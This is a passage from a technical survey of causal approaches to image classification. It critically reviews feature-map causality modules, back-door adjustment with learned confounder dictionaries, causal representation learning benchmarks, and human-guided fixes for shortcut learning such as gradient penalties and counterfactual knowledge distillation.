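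Lopez-Paz and colleagues put the probability of getting 20 out of 20 by chance at about one in a million. That calculation treats the categories as independent, although they share the same network features. The evidence is also indirect. They note that blacking out pixels is not an intervention on the scene, and that the feature and category scores cannot cause each other, since networks compute both from the same pixels. In a preliminary comparison between categories, the strongest results included "bus causes car" and "television causes chair", neither of which fits the definition by removal.

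### A module that compares feature maps

Carloni and Colantonio (2023), in *Exploiting Causality Signals in Medical Images*, tried to use such signals for classification. Their module, which builds on a proposal by Terziyan and Vitko, rescales a CNN's last feature maps to values between 0 and 1 and treats each value as the probability that a feature is present. For two maps A and B, it estimates

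P(A | B) = max(A) · max(B) / sum(B).

If P(A | B) is greater than P(B | A), the module treats A as a cause of B. But the two expressions have the same numerator, so the test is equivalent to checking whether sum(A) is greater than sum(B). Suppose A has a maximum of 0.8 and a sum of 4, while B has a maximum of 0.5 and a sum of 2. Then P(A | B) is 0.2 and P(B | A) is 0.1, and the module treats A as a cause of B because A is more active overall.

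An alternative version uses the Lehmer mean, LM(A) = Σ aᵖ⁺¹ / Σ aᵖ, where a runs over the values in A. It multiplies every value in A by every value in B, takes the Lehmer mean of the products, and divides the result by LM(B). The Lehmer mean of the products equals LM(A) · LM(B), so the supposed conditional probability is LM(A), whatever B contains. This version therefore also ranks maps by a measure of their own activity.

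The module weights each map by the number of maps it "causes" minus the number that "cause" it, and sets negative weights to zero. Unless there are ties, this strengthens the more active half of the maps. Carloni and Colantonio also tried the reverse, which strengthens the less active half. The table gives accuracy on breast tissue and prostate scans, shown as a range where they tested two forms of weighting.

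| | Breast tissue | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet18 | 88.5% | 68.4% |
| Weighted towards "causes" | 91.1–91.3% | 70.3–71.8% |
| Weighted towards "effects" | 90.7–91.6% | 70.0–71.1% |
| Random weights | 81.6–82.2% | 49.6–67.2% |

Opposite weightings helped about equally, which is hard to reconcile with a causal explanation. The poor results with random weights suggest that the activity ranking is useful, but it works as a form of attention. Part of the gain may also come from model selection, since each weighted network was chosen from seven versions and the ordinary network had only one. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) presents the same module under the heading "feature co-occurrence", which more accurately describes what it uses.

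### Back-door adjustment without the confounder

Other networks claim to estimate the effect of an intervention with back-door adjustment, the formula behind the 16% in the metal-token example:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z).

*Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) gives two conditions for using back-door adjustment with a set of variables Z to estimate the effect of X on Y. No variable in Z may be an effect of X, and Z must block every path between X and Y that contains an arrow into X. In the token example, the hospital meets both conditions, and we know which hospital each patient attended.

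The formula cannot give an answer without that knowledge. The pooled pneumonia rates in the token example, 27.2% with a token and 4.8% without, could equally come from two hospitals with identical patients and practices. Adjustment would then leave both rates unchanged instead of giving 16%. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (2021) states that back-door adjustment cannot remove the effect of an unobserved confounder.

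Vision researchers often put a substitute in the confounder's place. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, trained a network to look at one object in a photograph, such as a toilet, and predict another, such as a person. Their substitute is a "confounder dictionary" of 80 vectors, each the average of the network's features for one category of object. To save computation, they average the scores over the dictionary before applying softmax, instead of averaging the probabilities afterwards. Their score is a sum of one term for x and one for z, so the prediction becomes

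P(Y | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁ · x + W₂ · c),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned weights and c is a weighted combination of the dictionary's vectors. In practice, the adjustment adds a context vector to an ordinary classifier. Every photograph uses the same dictionary, so the network never compares examples with different observed values of z, as P(Y | X, z) requires. The weights in c also depend on the features of the second object, the one whose category the network is supposed to predict.

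Wang and colleagues concede that some confounders, such as the wider scene, are unobserved, and they treat the visible objects as partial evidence of these confounders. Their features improved image captioning and question answering, which is evidence that the added context is useful, but not that the network estimates an intervention.

Later work has kept the dictionary but changed its contents. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) uses category averages in a vision-language model, and *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training* (2025) uses averages of clusters of tissue features. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) uses trainable vectors inside an attention layer to stand in for the confounder. Training adjusts these vectors to lower the loss, and nothing ensures that they represent a common cause of image and label.

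*Unsupervised Causal Prototypical Networks for De-biased Interpretable Dermoscopy Diagnosis* (2026) averages predictions over a learned "spurious dictionary" to block what it calls the back-door path S → X → Y. This path is a chain through X rather than a back-door path, so if it were the whole causal graph, there would be no confounding to remove.

*Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) has the network construct the confounder itself. An attention module divides the features into one part meant for the object and another for the context. The method sorts the training images into splits and trains the object part with IRM's penalty, so that one classifier works for every split. It then uses the context part to find new splits that differ strongly in how the context relates to the label, and repeats the process.

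They present this as back-door adjustment, with each split as one value of z. At test time, however, the network applies a single classifier to the object part instead of averaging predictions over the splits. This makes the method closer to IRM with learned environments, and the objections to IRM's penalty apply to it too. Their causal graph also includes an arrow from context to label, on the grounds that models inevitably use context for recognition. That reason describes how a classifier behaves, but the graph needs to describe how photographs and labels come about.

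Wang and colleagues identify a problem that affects adjustment even when the context is known. If every bird photographed in the sky has its wings spread, splitting the images by sky also splits them by wing position, and the penalty may remove a useful feature. Some combinations, such as fish in the sky, hardly exist.

The formula is also hard to apply when X is a whole photograph, because a photograph of a bird on grass already shows its context, and P(Y | X, z) has no clear meaning when z is water. X has to stand for the bird alone, which the network must first separate from the rest of the image. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) notes that adjustment methods implicitly redefine the causal feature as information decoded from the image, instead of a hidden factor that produced it. Generated images address this problem more directly by supplying the missing picture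 of the same bird on water.

### Independent features and interventions on them

Another approach treats features as causal if they predict the label and are independent of known nuisance factors. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) divides a network's features into one part for the label and one for each nuisance factor. A penalty reduces the mutual information between the label's part and the others, which is zero when they are independent. In two of the experiments, 90% of the training images in each class shared a particular value of each of two nuisance factors, such as the patient's sex. The table gives accuracy on test images with these correlations reversed.

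| | Age group from brain MRI | Fluid around the lungs from X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without the penalty | 42.9% | 42.6% |
| Rebalanced training images | 81.9% | 70.3% |
| MIMM-X | 82.8% | 70.4% |

Resampling the training images to balance the factors did about as well as the penalty, and better on brain scans without any correlation (87.3% against 82.6%). Fay and colleagues object to rebalancing mainly because it enlarged the brain-scan training set by 224%. Both methods require the developer to name the factors, and neither estimates the effect of an intervention. Full independence is also incompatible with perfect predictions on the training data. For example, if two equally common labels each go with a different sex in 90% of images, a perfect prediction of the label carries 0.53 bits of information about sex.

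Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, propose intervening on the features themselves, because stable features need not be causal. They test whether a segment of the features is necessary by replacing it with a segment from elsewhere in the training data and checking whether the prediction becomes wrong. They test whether it is sufficient by keeping it and replacing the rest. Both tests intervene on the classifier, so they can reveal what it relies on, but they don't establish what determines the correct label.

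The results also depend on how the network stores information. Suppose two features have the values 3 and 1. Another network could store their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, and still produce the same output for every image. Setting the first feature to zero in the original network gives 0 and 1. Setting the sum to zero in the other network leaves the difference at 2, which corresponds to original values of 1 and −1. Cheng and Li therefore require each segment to represent the same underlying factor in every domain. Causal representation learning is the study of when such hidden factors can be recovered from the images.

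## Recovering the hidden causes behind an image

A photograph depends on facts such as which objects are present, where they are and how the light falls on them. Each pixel reflects several of these facts at once. Causal representation learning tries to recover them as separate variables, together with the causal graph that connects them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe a model with two parts:

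zᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, uᵢ)

x = g(z₁, …, zₙ)

A structural causal model with noise uᵢ describes the hidden variables z, and the mixing function g turns them into the image x. Researchers see only x. For a chest X-ray, the hidden variables might include the cloudiness of the lungs, the exposure and the position of a metal token. A classifier that received these separately could use lung cloudiness and ignore the other two.

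Like invariant causal prediction, the programme assumes that each mechanism fᵢ stays the same when others change. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with the altitude and average temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. A model that predicts temperature from altitude in one country therefore carries over to the other, while a model that predicts altitude from temperature generally has to change.

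From this they derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that a small change in conditions usually alters only a few mechanisms. A change in lighting, for example, can alter every pixel in an image but only one hidden variable. A network with a separate component for each mechanism would need to relearn only the components whose mechanisms had changed, so it should need fewer examples in a new setting. Learning such a network is more ambitious than IRM, which is meant to find only features with a stable relation to one label.

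### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose an image depends on two independent hidden variables, z₁ for the cloudiness of the lungs and z₂ for the exposure. Both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables by rotating the first pair through 45 degrees:

v₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

v₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The rotated variables are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, because the joint density depends only on the distance from the origin, which a rotation preserves. A second mixing function that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces the same images with the same frequencies, so we cannot tell from any number of images which model is right. The variables in the first model are cloudiness and exposure, while each variable in the second is a blend of the two, so making the lungs cloudier changes both blends.

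Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any two or more independent hidden variables with a density, not just Gaussian ones. There are always infinitely many invertible transformations that leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A 45-degree rotation would change a uniform distribution on a square, but more complicated transformations mix the variables without changing their distribution. The theorem covers only independent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend to dependent ones. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) states more generally that the hidden variables are not identifiable unless researchers restrict the mixing function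 or the distribution of z.

The theorem shows that no method is guaranteed to recover the hidden factors without assumptions, but a method could still succeed in practice if its inductive bias happened to suit the data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of simple images with known factors. The random starting point and the settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

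### What interventions add

Data from interventions can remove the ambiguity. Suppose a second set of images comes from a setting where the mean of z₁ is 1 instead of 0, while z₂ and the mixing function are the same. Each image then becomes more or less frequent by a factor that depends only on its hidden variables:

ln [ frequency in the second set / frequency in the first set ] = z₁ − ½.

A network trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate this ratio, and so recover z₁ without labels for it. Another set in which only z₂ shifts would reveal z₂. If z₁ has causes of its own, the ratio may also depend on them.

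The result is weaker when an intervention affects several variables. If both means rise by 1, the logarithm is z₁ + z₂ − 1, which gives only the sum of the variables. If one mean rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, it gives their difference. The sum and difference together contain all the information about the pair, but they don't identify cloudiness and exposure as the separate variables.

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of recovery. In elementwise recovery, each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable, though the learned variables may be in any order. In block recovery, a group of learned variables is an invertible function of a group of true variables, with nothing mixed in from outside that group.

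The existing guarantees of elementwise recovery for general mixing functions make strong demands, which Acartürk and colleagues list:

- Each intervention changes one hidden variable and cuts it off from its usual causes.
- Every variable undergoes two sufficiently different interventions.
- The examples within each environment are independent.
- Researchers know how many hidden variables there are.
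- The mixing function is smooth and never gives two settings of the hidden variables the same image.

Acartürk and colleagues give conditions for recovering a block of variables when each intervention may change several variables at once and its targets are unknown. The block must contain the direct causes of all its members, and the interventions must together vary it in as many independent directions as it has variables. In simulated images of a robot, their method retained substantial information about the relevant block even though the data violated other assumptions of the method.

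These weaker conditions are closer to those of photographic datasets, but they are still hard to meet. Two hospitals may differ in patients, machines, exposure and token placement all at once, so comparing them would show the combined effect of these differences rather than the effect of a separate intervention on each.

Even elementwise recovery does not determine the scale of each variable. For example, a method may return the cube of the exposure instead of the exposure itself. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain that this does no harm when the variable is a confounder to adjust for, because its cube carries the same information. But when the variable is the treatment or the outcome, researchers cannot estimate the average size of the effect without knowing the scale.

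### Paired views and time series

Another group of methods uses two or more views of the same situation, such as a photograph and a sensor reading. Some hidden variables influence both views, while others influence only one. The network learns to produce matching representations of the two views while keeping as much information as possible. Under suitable assumptions, including that each view is an invertible function of the variables behind it, the representation contains all the information about the shared variables ("content") and none about the rest ("style"). This is block recovery, so the shared variables can remain mixed with one another.

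Data augmentation can create a pair of related images from a single photograph, for example by recolouring it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that this can separate content from style. The designer's choice of alterations determines which properties count as content. Recolouring makes colour part of the style, which would be a mistake if colour were part of the evidence for a diagnosis. A metal token that appears in both versions of an X-ray counts as content, so the guarantee does not protect against shortcuts that the alterations leave intact.

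Time series give information about how the hidden variables change. One method, CITRIS, assumes that the variables at each step depend only on those at the previous step, and that researchers know which variable was intervened on and when. Under these assumptions, it is guaranteed in theory to recover the part of each variable that the interventions affect, up to an invertible transformation. A collection of unrelated photographs has neither a time order nor a record of interventions.

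### The light tunnel

Most tests of these methods use synthetic data built to satisfy the method's own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a physical device, a light tunnel with a lamp at one end, a camera at the other and two rotating polarising filters between them. Five inputs determine the picture: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets the inputs, so the true causes of every image are known. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could reliably read all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

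They tested one method from each family. For the interventional family, they chose a contrastive method by Buchholz and colleagues. They drew the inputs from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise, as the method assumes, and collected 10,000 images from each of six environments. One environment had no intervention, and in each of the other five they shifted the mean of one input. They also made a simulated version of the data, in which a small network generated each image from the same inputs, without the noise of a real lamp and camera.

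The usual score for this task is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each learned variable with a different true one, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total correlation, and averages the absolute correlations. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Contrastive method | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true causes (MCC) | 0.285 | 0.891 |
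| Errors in the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real images, the method also returned very different graphs from run to run. Gamella and colleagues attribute the failure to noise, because the method assumes that the hidden variables determine the image exactly. This is consistent with the earlier example, since the frequency ratio no longer gives the exact value of the changed variable when noise allows different inputs to produce the same image.

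The multiview method received the images, light and current measurements that depend only on the three colours, and a separate sensor reading for each filter angle. It recovered the colours from the images and the light and current measurements. It failed to recover either angle from the images and the matching angle sensor, although the sensor reading was almost a direct copy of the angle. The part of the network that processes images had not learned the angles, even though the same architecture could learn them when trained on the correct values. The method did not do markedly better on simulated images.

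The CITRIS experiment used a recorded sequence of 100,000 observations. R² measured the share of each true cause's variance that each group of learned variables explained. It should be near 1 for the matching cause and near 0 for the others. R² averaged 0.09 for matching causes on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the highest value for a non-matching cause averaged 0.62 and 0.64, respectively. The experiment left out a model-selection step from the original work because that step requires access to the true causes, but intermediate checks gave no sign that leaving it out had made the model worse.

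Gamella and colleagues note limits to these conclusions. The computer generated the causal relations among the inputs, so the experiment tests assumptions about how causes become images, not whether the assumed causal models fit the real world. They also regard only failure as truly informative, because a method that worked on such a simple device might still fail elsewhere. The multiview method and CITRIS did equally poorly on simulated data, so the researchers couldn't rule out the architecture or the amount of data as the reason. They also tested only one method from each family, chosen partly because its code was available. The contrastive result is the most informative of the three because the same method did well on simulated images and failed on real ones.

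### The dispute over scores

After discussions with Francesco Locatello and others, Gamella and colleagues corrected a statement about R² and clarified that different inputs to the light tunnel do produce different images. The closest thing to a published reply is from Yao and colleagues in Locatello's group. They don't dispute the light-tunnel results, and cite them to support their argument that the usual scores are misleading when the hidden variables cause one another.

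Suppose z₂ = 2z₁ + noise, where z₁ and the noise each have variance 1. A representation that contains only z₁ predicts z₂ with an R² of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The score is high because of the causal link between the variables, even though the representation contains no separate information about z₂.

MCC has a similar weakness. A model might learn z₁ + ½z₂ and ½z₁ + z₂, each of which mixes the true variables z₁ and z₂. If the true variables have equal variance, the MCC is 0.89 when they are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. The score of 0.891 on simulated light-tunnel images is therefore compatible with substantial mixing. But correlated causes cannot explain the low score on real images, because they tend to raise the MCC.

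In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the common scores on representations they had built by hand, so the right answer was known. Every score failed in at least one common situation. In one test, a representation made of pure noise had an MCC of 0.83, because it had half as many variables as there were examples and some of them matched the true factors by chance. MCC can also be too low, for instance when information about one factor is spread over several learned variables.

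Yao and colleagues propose a different measure, T-MEX. For each learned variable, it tests whether a true cause still provides information once all the other true causes are known, and counts the results that differ from the pattern the theory predicts. In a simulation with three hidden variables, they trained one model to isolate z₁ and made a corrupted copy by mixing in z₂ and z₃. The average T-MEX was 0.12 for the good model and 2.00 for the corrupted one. R² for z₂ was 0.75 for the good model and 0.54 for the corrupted one, although a measure of contamination should be higher for the corrupted model. T-MEX still requires the true values of the hidden variables, so it cannot check a representation of photographs whose causes nobody has recorded.

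### More realistic simulated scenes

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of about 200,000 rendered images and 140,000 videos, with scenes ranging from physics experiments to robots and traffic. The simulation records the true causes in each scene, which number from three to more than 100. The table gives average scores on three kinds of still image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder compressing a spring, and the refraction of light. R² here measures how well the learned variables together predict the true ones.

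| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the true causes | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (differences between environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (few links between variables) | 0.26 | 0.32 |

The multiview and contrastive methods aim only at block recovery, so their low MCC doesn't contradict their theory. But their high R² is weak evidence of success, because a network that kept all the information in the image, in any mixture, could score just as well.

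The images did not meet the assumptions of the other two methods either. The theory behind the sufficient-change method requires at least 2n + 1 environments if n hidden variables change between them. The data had four, enough for only one changing variable. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough environments, the method's MCC clearly improved. In another test, on images of people in rooms, they gave the method incorrect environment labels, and its R² fell to −6.77, far worse than always predicting the average.

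Results on video were no better. Five methods for time series scored an MCC between 0.17 and 0.25 on two scenes, one of falling objects and one of a robot.

The causal assumptions are only part of what determines such results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, describe these methods as minimising a sum:

task loss + λ · causal constraint.

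Researchers try to recover the hidden causes behind an image by training a model on a task and adding a causal constraint. The task might be to reconstruct the image, fill in a hidden part or match two versions of it. The constraint might favour few causal links or require some variables to stay the same across views. In experiments on CausalVerse, Li and colleagues found that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the task it was paired with. Identifiability theorists have concentrated on the constraints, which may help to explain why their guarantees have predicted performance poorly.

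### Classifying ordinary photographs

None of these experiments shows that recovering hidden causes improves the classification of ordinary photographs. Researchers would have to show both that a method had recovered the causes and that the recovery raised accuracy. The main obstacle is confirming the recovery, since photographs come without a record of their true causes. Chen and colleagues note that many papers use image classification to evaluate causal representations, but that a gain could come from any correlation relevant to the task. Yao and colleagues claim that earlier work has shown models with identified causal structure to be more robust, but where that work used photographs, the claim has the same problem.

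The available evidence on simple images doesn't show that representations that separate the known factors better help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested for this benefit and found no sign of it. Their methods assumed independent factors and used no interventions or paired views, so the result doesn't settle the question for newer methods.

Yao and colleagues come closest to a real-world test by using videos of ants. The task was to identify whether an ant was grooming in each frame, then estimate how exposure to a pathogen affected grooming. From a set of 2,400 networks, they compared those with accuracy above 80%. Some networks' outputs carried no detectable information about the exposure beyond what the true behaviour explained. These networks were more accurate on average and gave less biased estimates of the effect. However, the networks learned to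 recognise grooming from human labels, so the experiment tests how well supervised networks measure a labelled behaviour, not whether they recover hidden causes.

*Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks that test classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of images. Its network processes colour, texture and shape separately and adjusts the weight of each. The researchers chose these three factors in advance, by analogy with human vision, so the network didn't have to discover them from the data. They also assumed that shape is the most reliable. Their results support these choices for the images they tested.

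## Guidance from people who know which evidence counts

When two properties are perfectly correlated in the training images, as when waterbirds always appear on water, the images can't show which one determines the label. Recovering the hidden causes behind the images wouldn't change this, so a person has to supply the missing fact. They can mark the relevant part of an image, judge an edited image, pick out a suspicious group of images or say which objects are alike.

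Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a small dataset in which either of two rules classifies every image correctly. Each image has 5 × 5 pixels in four possible colours. In the first class, the four corners share one colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in colour. In the second class, neither is true. Their network learned the corner rule from every random starting point. When they marked the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, the network learned the top-row rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

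### Marking pixels that should not matter

Ross and colleagues put the person's marks into the loss. For one image with pixels x(d) and label y, let p(k) be the predicted probability of class k, and let A(d) be 1 for pixels that the person marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The loss is

−log p(y) + λ · Σ_d [ A(d) · ∂(Σₖ log p(k)) / ∂x(d) ]²,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The derivative in the second term measures how much the log-probabilities, added together, would change if pixel d became slightly brighter. The penalty therefore grows when the output is sensitive to marked pixels.

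Suppose a picture of a digit has a grey 4 × 4 pixel patch in one corner, and a classifier has to choose between two digits. Its score is f = a·S + b·C, where S is the evidence from the pen strokes and C is the average brightness of the patch. S and C both equal 1 in this picture. One classifier has a = 1 and b = 2, and another has a = 3 and b = 0. Both score 3, so both give the correct digit a probability of 95.3% and have a cross-entropy of 0.049. Ordinary training therefore does not distinguish between them.

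The penalty is 0.205λ for the first classifier and zero for the second. In the first, each of the 16 patch pixels contributes 2/16 = 0.125 to the score per unit of brightness, and the sum of the two log-probabilities changes by 1 − 2 × 0.953 = −0.905 per unit of score. The derivative of that sum with respect to each patch pixel is therefore −0.113, and the squares of the 16 derivatives add up to 0.205.

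A classifier that gives both digits a probability of 50% for every image also has no penalty, so a very large λ reduces the network to guessing, as Ross and colleagues found. They couldn't use validation accuracy to choose λ, because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. They recommend a value that makes the two terms of the loss roughly equal.

They tested the method on Decoy MNIST, a set of images in which the shade of a patch in a random corner reveals the digit in training but is random at test. Ordinary training gave 99.6% accuracy on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the patches marked, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on plain MNIST. The network was fully connected, but the loss works for any network with computable gradients.

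Ross and colleagues also proposed a version for people who can't say in advance what is irrelevant. It trains a network, marks the pixels with the largest gradients, and trains another network to avoid them. After several rounds, an expert chooses among classifiers that are accurate for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on plain MNIST, but later ones began to use the patches again.

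### Rewarding the right region

A mask can also mark where the evidence is, and is then often called a rationale. Some methods reward a network when its attribution map highlights the marked region. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared this reward with penalties and with a third use of masks, which adds copies of the training images with new content in the shortcut region. One of the penalties applies to Grad-CAM maps, which use gradients to weight a network's feature maps. The table gives test accuracy for four of the six methods compared.

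| | Decoy MNIST | Decoy Fashion-MNIST | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no patches | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Ordinary training | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Reward for the right region | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Altered copies | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The reward failed completely on the clothing images. A network can highlight the clothing and still use the patch, so rewarding it for highlighting the right evidence doesn't stop it from also using the wrong evidence.

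In the skin lesion images, the known shortcut is a coloured patch stuck to the skin. No method raised accuracy on these images. The penalty on Grad-CAM maps reduced average activation on the patches from 35.2% to 0.9% while accuracy stayed the same, so a better-looking attribution map is weak evidence of a better classifier.

Different kinds of map can also give different results. On Decoy MNIST, Friedrich and colleagues found that the penalty on input gradients reduced activation on the patch from 23.1% to zero when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that a penalty on the map can't guarantee a change in what the network uses, because earlier work had shown that someone can alter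 a network so that its attribution maps look entirely different while its predictions stay the same.

Friedrich and colleagues also tested what happens when the person makes mistakes. With masks that covered only part of the patch, the input-gradient penalty still raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 percentage points, compared with 19.9 for correct masks. The gain from training on altered copies fell from 20 points to 6.7, because part of the patch remained in every copy. One penalty method, CDEP, gained 17.8 points from arbitrary masks and 18.2 from correct ones, so its improvement can't have come mainly from the person's knowledge.

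### Coarse masks and missing backgrounds

Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to the seemingly simpler remedy of deleting everything outside the relevant region before training, because people draw imprecise masks and deletion would make the masks' errors permanent. Even an accurate mask may leave a shortcut inside the object. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) report such a case in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.) They trained a classifier on pictures of rat ovarian follicles, the structures in which egg cells develop, to separate "primordial" from "growing" follicles, which differ in the number of cell layers around the egg. They blacked out everything beyond a circle inside each detected follicle, but the classifier still relied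 on the follicle's size.

Radiologists often draw boxes instead of outlines because boxes take less work. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, used boxes for 14 kinds of abnormality on 15,000 chest X-rays. A box around a lesion also contains healthy tissue, so rewarding a network for highlighting the whole box would teach it to use that tissue. Faruqui and Dubey made a separate Grad-CAM map for each abnormality and penalised the share of the map's strongest part that fell outside the box. The table shows the effect of adding this penalty at full strength. Mean average precision measures how well the classifier ranks images with an abnormality above those without it, and 1 is perfect.

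| | Share of the map inside the boxes | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (CNN) | 14.0% → 62.5% | 0.635 → 0.669 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 5.2% → 55.1% | 0.506 → 0.575 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 6.0% → 40.3% | 0.539 → 0.535 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 9.5% → 57.0% | 0.621 → 0.666 |

The maps improved far more than the predictions. Each figure comes from a single training run. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. Faruqui and Dubey say that closer agreement with the boxes isn't direct evidence that the map shows what caused the prediction.

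Automatic segmentation saves the labour of drawing masks but may select the wrong part of the image. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) blurred everything outside the masks in test photographs and measured the accuracy of five trained classifiers. All five did better with masks from a small network that they had trained for the task than with masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation program. The comparison favours the small network because it learns to select the regions that let the classifier predict the correct label. It would also select a corner patch if that patch predicted the label. Masks learned from the labels lack the information that a person drawing them would have added.

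Hong and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for good masks, but part of it fails as stated. They claim that when the labels have the same spread in two settings, a classifier's squared error changes by at most four times the change in its average output. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and a classifier outputs 0 in the first setting but +1 and −1 equally often in the second. Its average output is 0 in both settings, but its squared error rises from 0 to 1.

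### Verdicts on edited images

Bender and colleagues noticed the reliance on follicle size only when they stopped looking at attribution maps. The maps suggested that the network wasn't using the cell layers but gave no clue to what it used instead. They then had an image generator alter each follicle until the classifier changed its answer, and the follicles grew or shrank. Their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, turns this kind of picture into a question for a teacher:

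1. Take a training image and choose a different label for it.
2. Use an image generator to alter the image until the classifier predicts that label.
3. Show the teacher both versions and ask whether the property that determines the label has really changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the altered image to the training set with its original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat the procedure with new images.

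When the classifier mistakes an enlarged primordial follicle for a growing one, for example, the teacher sees that no cell layer has appeared and rejects the change. The training set gains a large primordial follicle, the kind of exception it lacked. Image generators can also produce exceptions without a judge, but here the teacher doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance. The first version of the method also added the changes the teacher accepted, under their new label, while *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* adds only the rejected ones.

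The share of changes that the teacher accepts also helps to decide when to stop. Bender and colleagues call this feedback accuracy and compute it on validation images. In one of their tests, feedback accuracy and accuracy on images without the shortcut both rose, while ordinary validation accuracy fell.

Bender and colleagues first used a human teacher, on the follicle images. After three rounds of 100 altered images, the generator changed the cell layers instead of the size. They report no accuracy for this result because they had no follicle data without the correlation. To measure accuracy, they turned to CelebA portraits and added a copyright tag, a shift in brightness or a shift in colour as a shortcut for the blond-hair task. With the strongest correlations, ordinary classifiers were almost perfect on their own validation images but fell to as low as 50% when hair and shortcut were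 unrelated. The correction brought accuracy closer to the 91% of the teacher, an "oracle" network trained on data without the correlation. Accuracy also rose when an oracle taught a classifier of colorectal tissue images, where the shortcut was the strength of a stain, but they leave open whether the classifier's new strategy makes medical sense.

The later paper uses five datasets. The first four each have 1,000 images and a strong correlation between shortcut and label. In the Square dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

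| Dataset | Shortcut | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | Oracle | 51.1% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, smiling | Copyright tag | Oracle | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | Oracle | 72.7% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 (cancer in tissue) | Hospital | Oracle | 55.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Size | Not specified | 65.9% | 83.9% |

The follicle data are the most realistic of the five. They contain 776 small primordial and 459 large growing follicles, but only 155 large primordial and 117 small growing ones. A rule based on size alone would classify 82% of them correctly.

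In the later paper, humans gave verdicts only in a separate test on the Square dataset, with a weaker correlation. One round of human feedback improved the classifier, though less than one round with the oracle. Random verdicts reduced its accuracy to chance, so the benefit came from the teacher's knowledge, not the extra images. Bender and colleagues had found that human and oracle teachers gave similar results on portraits with a brightness shift. Only these two tests in the two papers measured results with human teachers, and both used artificial shortcuts.

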